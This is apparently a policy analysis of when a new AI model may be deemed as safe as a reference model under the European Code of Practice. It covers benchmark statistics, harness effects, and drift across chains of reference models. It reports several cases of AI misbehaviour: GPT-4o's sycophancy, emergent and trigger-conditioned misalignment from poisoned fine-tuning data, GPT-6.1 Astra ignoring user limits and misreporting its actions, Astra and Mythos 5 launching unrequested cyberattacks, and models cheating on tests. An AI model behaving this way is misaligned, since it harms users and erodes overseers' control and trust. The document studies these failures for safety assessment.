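An ordinary significance test looks for strong evidence of a difference. A small enough test will almost never find one, so a non-significant result is little evidence that risk has not risen. A developer that wants to claim no added risk needs a non-inferiority test, which is also used in drug trials. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines one method as non-inferior to another if it is worse by less than a margin that the researchers fixed before seeing the data. In a safety comparison, "worse" means more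 capable of harm. If the developer set the margin at 2 points, for example, it would clear the new model only if the upper limit of the confidence interval for the increase was below 2 points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends deriving the margin from a practical criterion instead of picking a round number. In this case, the margin would be the largest gain in capability that makes no difference in any risk scenario.

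If both models score 60%, the developer needs about 3,250 questions to limit the possible rise to 2 points. Even then, a new model that is truly equal to the reference would pass only about half the time, because it will often score slightly higher by chance. An 80% chance of passing requires about 7,400 questions.

The Code's phrase "margin of error" could mean either the rise a developer tolerates or the noise in its test. If the developer used the noise as its margin, a less precise test would be easier to pass. A test of 200 questions would allow the new model to score 8 points higher, while a test of 3,250 questions would allow only 2. A non-inferiority test has the opposite effect, because less precision makes the claim that risk has not risen harder to support. This approach fits better with the Code's requirement that a safety margin cover measurement errors.

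### Comparing answers question by question

A developer can learn more from the same questions by comparing the two models' answers to each one. Many of the same questions are usually hard for both models, so part of the luck in choosing the questions affects both scores equally and cancels out. The remaining uncertainty depends on d, the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right. If the overall scores are equal, the standard error of the difference between them is √(d/n), where n is the number of questions.

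If two models each score 60% and their answers are unrelated, d is 48%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between models and their compressed versions, which take up less memory, and found a typical d of 12%. Separately trained models probably disagree more often. The table includes an invented middle case of 30%.

| Questions that exactly one model gets right | Rise still possible after equal scores on 200 questions | Questions needed to limit the rise to 2 points, if scores are equal | Questions needed for an 80% chance that a truly equal model passes |
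|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 8.1 points | 3,250 | 7,400 |
| 30% | 6.4 points | 2,030 | 4,600 |
| 12% | 4.0 points | 810 | 1,900 |

Tests of dangerous skills are often much smaller than this. The Virology Capabilities Test is a widely used set of 322 questions about failed experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Even if two models disagreed on only 12% of them, equal scores would be consistent with a true rise of about 3 points. Opus 5 scored 3 points higher than Mythos 5 on virology questions. On a test of this size, with disagreement on 30% of the questions, a 3-point gap could be due to chance, but the true lead could also be 8 points.

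Developers can reduce the noise by having each model answer every question several times. In an example by Miller, four answers per question halved the variance of a score (the square of its standard error). No number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds, because repeating questions does not add new ones.

A test with related questions is less precise than one with the same number of unrelated questions. One reading test has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. A biology test with ten questions about each of twenty experiments could have the same problem. Developers may often overlook such effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard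 errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

A model's knowledge can also change without changing its total score. In 145 of the comparisons that Singh collected, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. A new model could answer ten fewer questions correctly on textbook biology and ten more on the laboratory steps where amateurs usually fail. Its total would stay the same, but it would be more useful to an attacker.

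### Ten scores that must all be no higher

Some of these problems get worse when a developer runs several tests. Suppose two models are truly equal and the developer compares them on ten benchmarks. Without a margin, the new model has roughly an even chance of scoring no higher than the reference model on each one. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. In practice, a model that does well on one biology test tends to do well on others, which improves the odds, but most equal models would still fail.

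Some margin is therefore necessary. With 200 unrelated questions per benchmark and a margin of 8 points, a model equal to the reference passes all ten benchmarks about 60% of the time. Raising this to 95% would take a margin of nearly 13 points, but then a model that was really 10 points better on one of the benchmarks would still pass about two times in three. Larger tests allow a smaller margin. With 3,250 questions per benchmark, a margin of about 3 points would be enough for an equal model to pass 95% of the time.

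The developer could also average the ten scores, which would reduce the noise but could hide a large rise in one dangerous skill behind small falls in the others. If it reports each score separately, it has to correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after this correction.

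### How the test set-up changes the score

All these calculations assume that the two models took the same test under the same conditions. Those conditions include the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and manages what it remembers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) shows how much the harness can affect a score. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which it uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's memory-management features. A developer that tested the reference model with one harness and the new model with the other could record a difference of about 37 points even if the models were identical.

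Smaller choices in how a test is run can also change the score. Singh applied two different rules for extracting a model's final answer to the same output on a mathematics test. The score was 23.2% under one rule and 56.6% under the other. Scores on tests of behaviour can also depend on the setup. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four safety benchmarks, with and without three kinds of surrounding software. It established that the software changed the score by less than 2 points in only 4 of the 12 comparisons. On a test of social bias, one kind of software lowered the score by 8.3 points.

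The number of attempts also affects results. A model that solves a hacking problem in one attempt out of ten has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in twelve independent attempts. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts in its cyber tests of GPT-5, while Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic also described its elicitation methods for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the institute found no mention of such methods for the leading models of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

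A reference model's old score may come from a weaker set-up than the one its developer uses now. Suppose the reference scored 50 on a cyber test a year ago, and the new model scores 58 with better tools. The tools might account for the whole increase, so the developer should retest the reference with those tools. If the reference now scores 60, the new model meets the benchmark condition. However, the developer accepted the reference's risk when it believed the score was 50, so it also has to ask whether it would have accepted that risk at 60. Otherwise, it has only shown that the new model is no worse than one it had underestimated.

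The more dangerous mistake is to put less effort into testing the new model than the reference. Using the same harness for both does not always prevent this, since a harness built for the older model may suit the new one badly. Attackers will use whatever works best, so the developer should look for the best score each model can reach with a similar amount of time and money. Even then, a low score may be misleading, since models now more often distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

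### Tests that are too easy or contain errors

A benchmark stops being useful for comparison when the reference model scores close to the maximum. If the reference scores 98%, no new model can score more than 2 points higher, however capable it is, so any new model would pass if the developer allowed a margin of 2 points.

Developers used to rely on biology benchmarks to argue that their models were not yet dangerous, because the models did worse than human experts. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who co-authored a 2026 trial on AI assistance in the laboratory explains why this argument no longer works. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and models now outperform experts on most such tests. SecureBio found that one unreleased model beat every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test.

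Models can outscore experts on a test and still be well short of a perfect score. In the Hindustan Times article, experts scored 22% on the virology test and recent models scored 55% to 61%. Scores in that range leave room to rank two models, so the test can still support a comparison even though it can no longer show that either model is safe. The comparison then depends even more on other evidence that the reference model is safe. Harder tests can also restore some room for scores to rise. Models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on *LABBench2* (2026) than on the older biology benchmark it succeeded, partly because they had to write their own answers and work with realistic files.

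Errors in the questions are harder to notice. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) covers OpenAI's audit of a popular benchmark of 500 programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that is better at programming gains little on such problems, so they can hide a real improvement. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. If the reference model had memorised more answers than the new model, the new model could score lower despite being more skilled.

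### Whether scores correspond to harm

Even a precise benchmark measures only what a model can do in the test, while harm depends on what people achieve with the model's help. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a study of AI systems that operated a powerful microscope. In that study, systems that answered questions about the field well were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

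Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Yet the models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use them effectively. A higher model score therefore does not necessarily mean an equal gain for the person using it.

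The research non-profit Active Site tested whether the help extended to physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks in summer 2025, each participant worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

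The main result was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the group with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the group without it (6.6%). In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it.

However, the trial did not rule out that the models helped. It had the same limitation as a small benchmark, because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results pointed to a modest benefit. In the group with AI, 68.8% completed the cell task, compared with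 55.3% in the other group, and participants with AI generally got further through the procedures. When the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. They also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The researchers warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. For comparisons between models, the main limitation is that the trial compared AI with no AI, so it did not measure whether a model that scores 5 points higher helps people more.

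Newer evidence suggests that a small improvement could matter a lot. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reports a new analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks by SecureBio and RAND, a research institute. The original study recorded that, of the 60 people with AI who requested materials for the DNA task, 56 asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA and later used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another 4 used the wrong method, often after bad advice from a model. The other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 did.

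Choosing the right pieces is a task for a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants. They also coped better with badly worded questions. If all 60 people had chosen correctly, and 12 out of every 29 had then succeeded at the practical work, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is a rough upper estimate, since those who chose badly may also have been worse in the laboratory. Still, correcting one kind of mistake could double the success rate. On a 200-question benchmark, the same improvement might affect one question and add half a percentage point to the score, well within any margin a developer would probably allow.

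Helping more novices succeed in a laboratory would not increase the danger by the same factor either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak with a scenario in which a repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times as successful. This estimate is a judgement, but a developer has to make a similar one to say how large a rise in score is acceptable.

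### What would give a benchmark comparison more weight

Before testing the new model, a developer could write down its margin and explain, for each risk scenario, why a smaller rise would not matter. It should test both models again with current methods and enough questions to show whether any rise is within that margin. If one step stops most attackers, the developer should report results for that step separately, because an average could hide a gain there.

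Singh proposes that anyone claiming two models are equivalent should state the margin, test against it question by question, report how often the models disagree, give the number of questions required, and release the individual results. He examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none came with a numerical margin stated in advance or with the individual results for the tasks in question. Publishing detailed answers to questions about weapons would be unwise, but a developer could instead give the AI Office a list of which questions each model got right.

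Developers also need evidence that links benchmark scores to what people can do. In the post for METR, the trial's co-author suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on each model in between. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, so running a separate trial for every release is hardly practical. Money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such trials. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark and an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test, but it occupied a team of four for more than a year.

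The proposal assumes that a company can strengthen its safeguards if a later trial reveals more danger than the benchmarks suggested. This is possible for a model on the company's own servers. If people can download the model, the evidence has to be available before release.

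## Whether similar models can cause harm in different ways

A benchmark measures only the dangers its designers anticipated. A new model can match its reference on every benchmark and still cause harm in a way none of them covers, which is why the European test has separate conditions on new risk scenarios and known differences. Whether those conditions are enough depends on how often similar models behave differently and whether a developer can detect those differences before release.

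### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, so it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

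The update had gone through OpenAI's usual review. The company measured the model's skill at mathematics, coding and conversation, and ran safety tests that mostly checked whether it would help malicious users. Experts on the staff and a small group of users also tried it. The results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. However, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results.

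The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal, a score that steers the model towards certain responses during training. It was based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

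The benchmark condition in the European test would probably not have stopped this update, because it covers capabilities and sycophancy is a propensity. The condition on known differences would have been more likely to stop it, because OpenAI knew that it had added a reward signal and that some of its experts were uneasy. It is less clear that the harm would have counted as a systemic risk. The Code defines harmful manipulation as a strategic distortion of what people do or believe, which hardly describes flattery. But it also tells developers to consider public mental health, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

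OpenAI then committed to blocking releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if it could not measure them precisely. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give early feedback. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it looked minor, and it later concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch. Developers have most reason to rely on comparison with a reference model when an update looks small.

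### Narrow training with broad effects

Sycophancy was related to what OpenAI had rewarded, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found a change in behaviour that had no obvious connection with the training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws that users had not asked for, and did not warn them. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It recommended violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

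*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original 20% rate came from eight questions the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

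Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, and had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences. They trained each open model twice on secure code and twice on insecure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both runs, and both were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Three more did so in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, which fits this pattern.

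The misalignment also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven runs in which an open model became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping early, when the model had already learned at least 90% of the task. Emergent misalignment is therefore neither universal nor inevitable, but a developer can only stop in time if it tests during training for bad behaviour unrelated to the task.

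Such tests can also miss the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful training examples with harmless ones, as would happen if bad data slipped into a company's ordinary training set. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness. But when the researchers changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

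They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. This time the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code, although the questions still had nothing to do with programming.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers with the coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
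| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer that compared these models with the originals on the standard questions would have found almost no difference. Later training on harmless conversations did not reliably solve the problem, and some models still misbehaved in response to coding cues after 10,000 such examples. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and no company would knowingly train a product on poisoned recipes. But a company could include harmful examples by accident, or because somebody planted them.

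Even an accurate overall rate of misalignment can hide differences in the kinds of harm models cause. For *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate often had very different profiles. An earlier study they cite found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations. The first kind of behaviour matters more for loss of control and the second for users who follow the advice, so the two need different risk scenarios. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance.

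These experiments support the drafters' decision not to let a model qualify merely because its developer made it from a safe one. Training on a few thousand examples can change how a model behaves on subjects that none of the examples mention.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessors

An update can make a model worse in ways its developer did not plan, as OpenAI found in September 2026. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved the new version on 28 September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new version was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. The model sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*,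 adds that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. The company planned to investigate the cause. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. That change may also have caused the worse results, since a model that gives up less easily may be less likely to stop at a boundary. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with stopping at boundaries.

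Comparison worked well here because OpenAI could judge the new version against the previous one. But OpenAI found the problem by testing behaviour. Comparing capability scores would have shown only that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved.

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra itself is less consistent. Before its release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often it launched unrequested attacks on targets outside its task. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 made no such attacks in a smaller set of runs. Astra sometimes continued even after AISI had told it explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds.

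OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

Both results can be correct, because a model may respect limits in one kind of situation and ignore them in another. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Astra's greater skill could also explain part of the gap, since the institute counted completed attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at one set of long cyber exercises and Sol in 27%. This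 greater skill also means that Astra could not have qualified as similarly safe to Sol for cyber risk.

The disagreement still matters for models that could qualify for lighter scrutiny. A developer relying on OpenAI's test would have reported an improvement, while one using the institute's would have reported a serious decline. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. An outside evaluator found the decline, but a developer using the Code's exemption would not have had an outside evaluator before release.

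### Smaller and compressed models

In Campos's example, a developer assesses its largest model and does little extra work on the smaller ones. Research on emergent misalignment gives this approach some support. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more likely to become misaligned after training on insecure code, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the effect. If a certain kind of training hasn't misaligned the large model, it may well not misalign a smaller one either.

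However, the effect depends on the data as well as the size. In results that Schreiber and Goldstein cite from other researchers, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, while one with 8 billion parameters did so 0% to 9% of the time. When the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on insecure code instead, it gave no misaligned answers. A developer that tunes its small model on different data from the large one, for instance to sell it to clinics, can't assume the earlier result still applies.

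Developers often make small models by distilling larger ones. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which misalignment passed from one model to another through distillation. Domingues and colleagues list that experiment among those that produced misalignment from harmless or unrelated training data. If so, filtering out the larger model's bad outputs may not prevent the transfer. A small model could then share a fault that the developer missed in the large one, and the developer could be reassured by how similar the two models are.

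Distillation could also weaken a model's safeguards. Suppose a large model refuses dangerous requests, but the developer trains the small one only on the large model's answers to programming questions. The small model may learn to program almost as well without learning when to refuse. It would then score slightly lower on benchmarks, as the European test requires, but have much weaker safeguards.

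Compressing a model, by storing its parameters less precisely or removing some of them, can also change its answers without changing its overall score. Singh compared compressed models with their originals and found that two versions with identical accuracy usually got different questions right. Refusals could shift in the same way. For example, a model and its compressed version might each refuse 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests. If the compressed version answers a different 20, the refusal rate is unchanged, but people can now get help that the original withheld. A developer should therefore compare the two versions request by request and look closely at each new failure. It should also attack the safeguards on both, since the compressed version may refuse plain requests as reliably as the original but fail more often under attack.

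### The same capability in a different setting

A model can become more dangerous without changing if its affordances change. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the European test's list of known differences includes capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations but not affordances. A developer therefore has to consider a new setting under the scenario condition or as one of the "other reasonable grounds" for thinking that the risk has risen.

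Tools allow a model to do what it could otherwise only describe. Mythos 5 took its unauthorised actions online during a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent used its internet access against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

More computing power and longer tasks have a similar effect. AISI has also found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how difficult a task it can complete. Two models that perform equally well in a one-hour test may therefore perform differently in a ten-hour one. Longer tasks also give a model more opportunities to go wrong. If a model has a 1% chance of overstepping its limits in each hour, and the hours are independent, its chance of doing so at least once in an eight-hour task is about 8%.

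A lower price helps an attacker who can keep trying after a failure, because the same money buys more attempts. Suppose an attack with the reference model succeeds 2% of the time, and a criminal has enough money for 10 attempts. The chance of at least one success is about 18%. If a new model succeeds only 1% of the time but costs a fifth as much, the criminal can make 50 attempts, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 39%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failed one does not alert the victim.

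The number of users matters most for harm that arises in ordinary use. In the following hypothetical example, the new model is half as risky each time someone uses it, but people use it five times as much.

| | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per month | 10 million | 50 million |
| Chance of serious harm per use | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 million |
| Expected cases of serious harm per month | 1 | 2.5 |

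The expected harm rises by a factor of 2.5. For it to stay the same, the risk per use would have to fall by 80%. If the developer keeps selling the reference model, it should add together the harm from both models. Suppose 8 million of the new model's uses come from customers who have switched. The reference model then has 2 million uses left and causes 0.2 cases a month, which brings the total to 2.7 cases a month.

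The calculation is less reliable for deliberate misuse, because five times as many customers do not necessarily include five times as many terrorists. If a terrorist could already use the reference model, a wider release of an equally capable one may add little risk. This does not apply if the reference model was available only to selected partners, as Mythos Preview was. Nearly every user, by contrast, is exposed to sycophancy. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had acted dangerously on the model's encouragement, that would have been 500 people a week.

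### How often an update brings a surprise

Defenders of comparison can reply that these failures were selected and that most updates cause no such failures. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its account describes withdrawing only one. Emergent misalignment appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, even though the researchers had trained all 12 on deliberately bad data.

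Some behaviour also stays much the same from one model to the next. AISI measured how often models cheated in cybersecurity tests, for instance by taking prohibited shortcuts. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that used either of the first two as a reference would have predicted the next model's cheating rate fairly well.

But a stable rate for one behaviour is weak evidence that the rate of another is stable. Cheating hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while unrequested attacks in the institute's other simulation rose from none to 6.3%, although that comparison is uncertain because GPT-5.5 had fewer runs. Rare faults also become likely over many releases. If one update in 50 has a serious hidden fault and a company releases ten updates a year, the chance of at least one such fault is about 18% in a year and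 64% in five years.

Defenders can also point to the European test's conditions on new scenarios and known differences, which are meant to catch a model like the sycophantic GPT-4o. This is a good answer when the developer already has a warning, as OpenAI did from its expert testers, but it is less convincing without one.

### What a developer can reasonably foresee

The scenario condition covers differences that a developer can "reasonably foresee", so it can hardly require a company to predict behaviour that nobody has observed or imagined. Before 2025, few people would have blamed a developer for not expecting that training on flawed code could make a model recommend violence. A developer that trains on code of doubtful quality today should know about the possibility, because researchers have published many experiments on it. Each new study or incident therefore adds to what developers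 can be expected to foresee. The Code encourages developers to keep up by listing literature reviews, incident databases and training data checks as ways to gather information about a risk.

"Reasonably" also suggests that the test is what a competent developer would have foreseen after a proper search, regardless of what this developer thought of. The Code does not state this explicitly, and the AI Office could interpret it differently. If this reading is right, a developer that searched well has met the condition even if it missed something. A developer that did not search has failed it, even if its model turns out to be harmless.

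A developer can often foresee that a model's behaviour will change without knowing how it will change. OpenAI may not have expected its update to encourage people's anger, but a reward signal is meant to change how a model responds, and users' preference for agreeable answers was well known. It would have been reasonable to require a test of how the new signal affected the model's honesty with users. Similarly, a developer that trains a model to persist with difficult tasks can foresee that it may persist when it should stop.

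The Code relies on monitoring after release to detect unforeseen changes. The Model Report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A developer that relies on comparison could include a clear difference in behaviour between the two models among these conditions, and monitor both models for it. This protects people best when the developer can withdraw the model quickly, as OpenAI did when it restored the old GPT-4o in about 24 hours.

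### A procedure for finding new scenarios

A developer can search for new scenarios before it looks at any benchmark scores, so that good results do not discourage the search. The Code requires open-ended testing but does not set out the steps. The sample framework by METR has sections on exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming and the use of their findings. Together with the cases above, these suggest the following order:

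1. List every difference between the reference and the new model, including training data, reward signals, size, safeguards, tools, price, expected users and the length of tasks. Consider the differences in combination, because the changes to GPT-4o had each looked harmless alone.
2. For each difference, ask who could do more harm with the new model, and what it might do that nobody requested. Include people who did not build the model, and check incidents that involved similar ones.
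3. Give specialists several days with both models without telling them which is new. Ask them to record anything that seems odd, even if they can't explain it.
4. Test the new model in the settings where customers will use it, with the same tools and tasks of realistic length. Add questions that resemble the training data, and report each kind of bad behaviour separately.
5. Write a scenario for every plausible new path to harm. If one differs materially from the reference model's scenarios, carry out the external evaluation for that risk.
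6. Run the benchmarks only after completing these steps. Then release the model to a small group first, and watch for the differences on the list.

The third step would have made the experts' unease about GPT-4o a formal part of the decision. A developer should also decide in advance who can stop the release on such evidence, because otherwise a favourable score will tend to outweigh a vague impression.

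The search will find common faults more easily than rare ones. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of conversations, specialists have a 95% chance of seeing it in 300 conversations. If it occurs in one conversation in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 for the same chance. A developer can automate much of that work, but the automated search must be able to detect the behaviour. OpenAI's automated tests did not measure the sycophancy that its experts had partly noticed.

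## How long a reference model stays a valid reference

A developer can search carefully for new dangers, find none, and still be wrong about its new model because it was wrong about the reference model. The reference model's assessment may be a year old. It may also have relied on a comparison with an earlier model, so the direct evidence of safety is older still. Supporters of full assessment doubt that a developer can pass a finding of safety from one model to the next in this way.

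### Drift through a chain of models

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model that scores 50 on a cyber benchmark, and treats a rise of up to 2 points as immaterial. Its next model scores 52 and passes. If the developer makes that model its new reference, one that scores 54 will pass too, and if it keeps updating the reference this way, the fifth new model can score 60. No single comparison has shown a material rise, but the fifth new model is 10 points above the only one the developer fully assessed. Small additions can also raise the danger across a whole market, but here one company can do it alone.

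Differences that benchmarks don't measure also add up. If each model has 50% more users than its predecessor, the fifth successor has more than seven times as many as the original. A developer might also add one tool per release: first a browser, then a command line, then the ability to work overnight. Each model may open much the same paths to harm as the one before it, even though the last can break into networks and the original could only give advice.

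Measurement errors accumulate as well. When two models each answer 60% of 200 unrelated questions correctly, a true rise of about 8 points remains possible. If the developer compares each of five successive models with the one before it, using 200 new questions each time, the standard error grows from 4.9 points for one comparison to √5 × 4.9, or about 11 points, for the total change. Five ties in a row are then compatible with a true rise of about 18 points. Testing the fifth model directly against the original would reduce this to about 8 points.

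The obvious remedy is to compare every new model with the original reference. In the example, the model that scores 52 still passes, but the one that scores 54 needs a full assessment. If the developer finds its risk acceptable, that model can become the new reference, because the developer has examined its dangers directly. With a rise of 2 points per release, every second model would need a full assessment. The developer would also have to keep the original model and its filters and tools working, to be able to repeat old tests with new methods.

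### What the Code allows as a reference

The Code seems to require something close to this remedy. If skipping external evaluation means a model has not completed the full assessment, that model can't serve as a reference. Every comparison must then use a fully assessed model or one from before July 2025, so no chain of references can form.

A developer could dispute this reading, because in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the duty to use external evaluators applies "unless" the model is similarly safe or safer. But under the rule on lost references, the skipped work is still outstanding, and under the recitals, signatories should interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Unlimited drift hardly serves that aim, so the stricter reading is probably better.

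Even on the looser reading, the developer would have to run its own tests on each model and judge the model's risk against tiers defined by capability. If those tests were accurate, the developer would notice if a model reached a higher tier. But it could release all five models in the chain without any external evaluation.

The exception for models from before July 2025 has no expiry date. It is of little use for a new flagship, since the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of July 2025. But a small, cheap model could still qualify by comparison with one of the older models. An older model can't serve as the reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable, but a developer that never investigated the model closely will know of few such grounds.

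### How a reference can fail without changing

The case for a model's safety can stop being valid even if the model's parameters stay the same. If someone publishes a new way around a model's filters, the developer's earlier tests no longer show how much protection those filters give. Better elicitation can reveal that the model was always more capable than its scores suggested. An incident can also cast doubt on several models at once, as when Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk in August 2026, which affected both Opus 5 and one of the models it had used as a reference.

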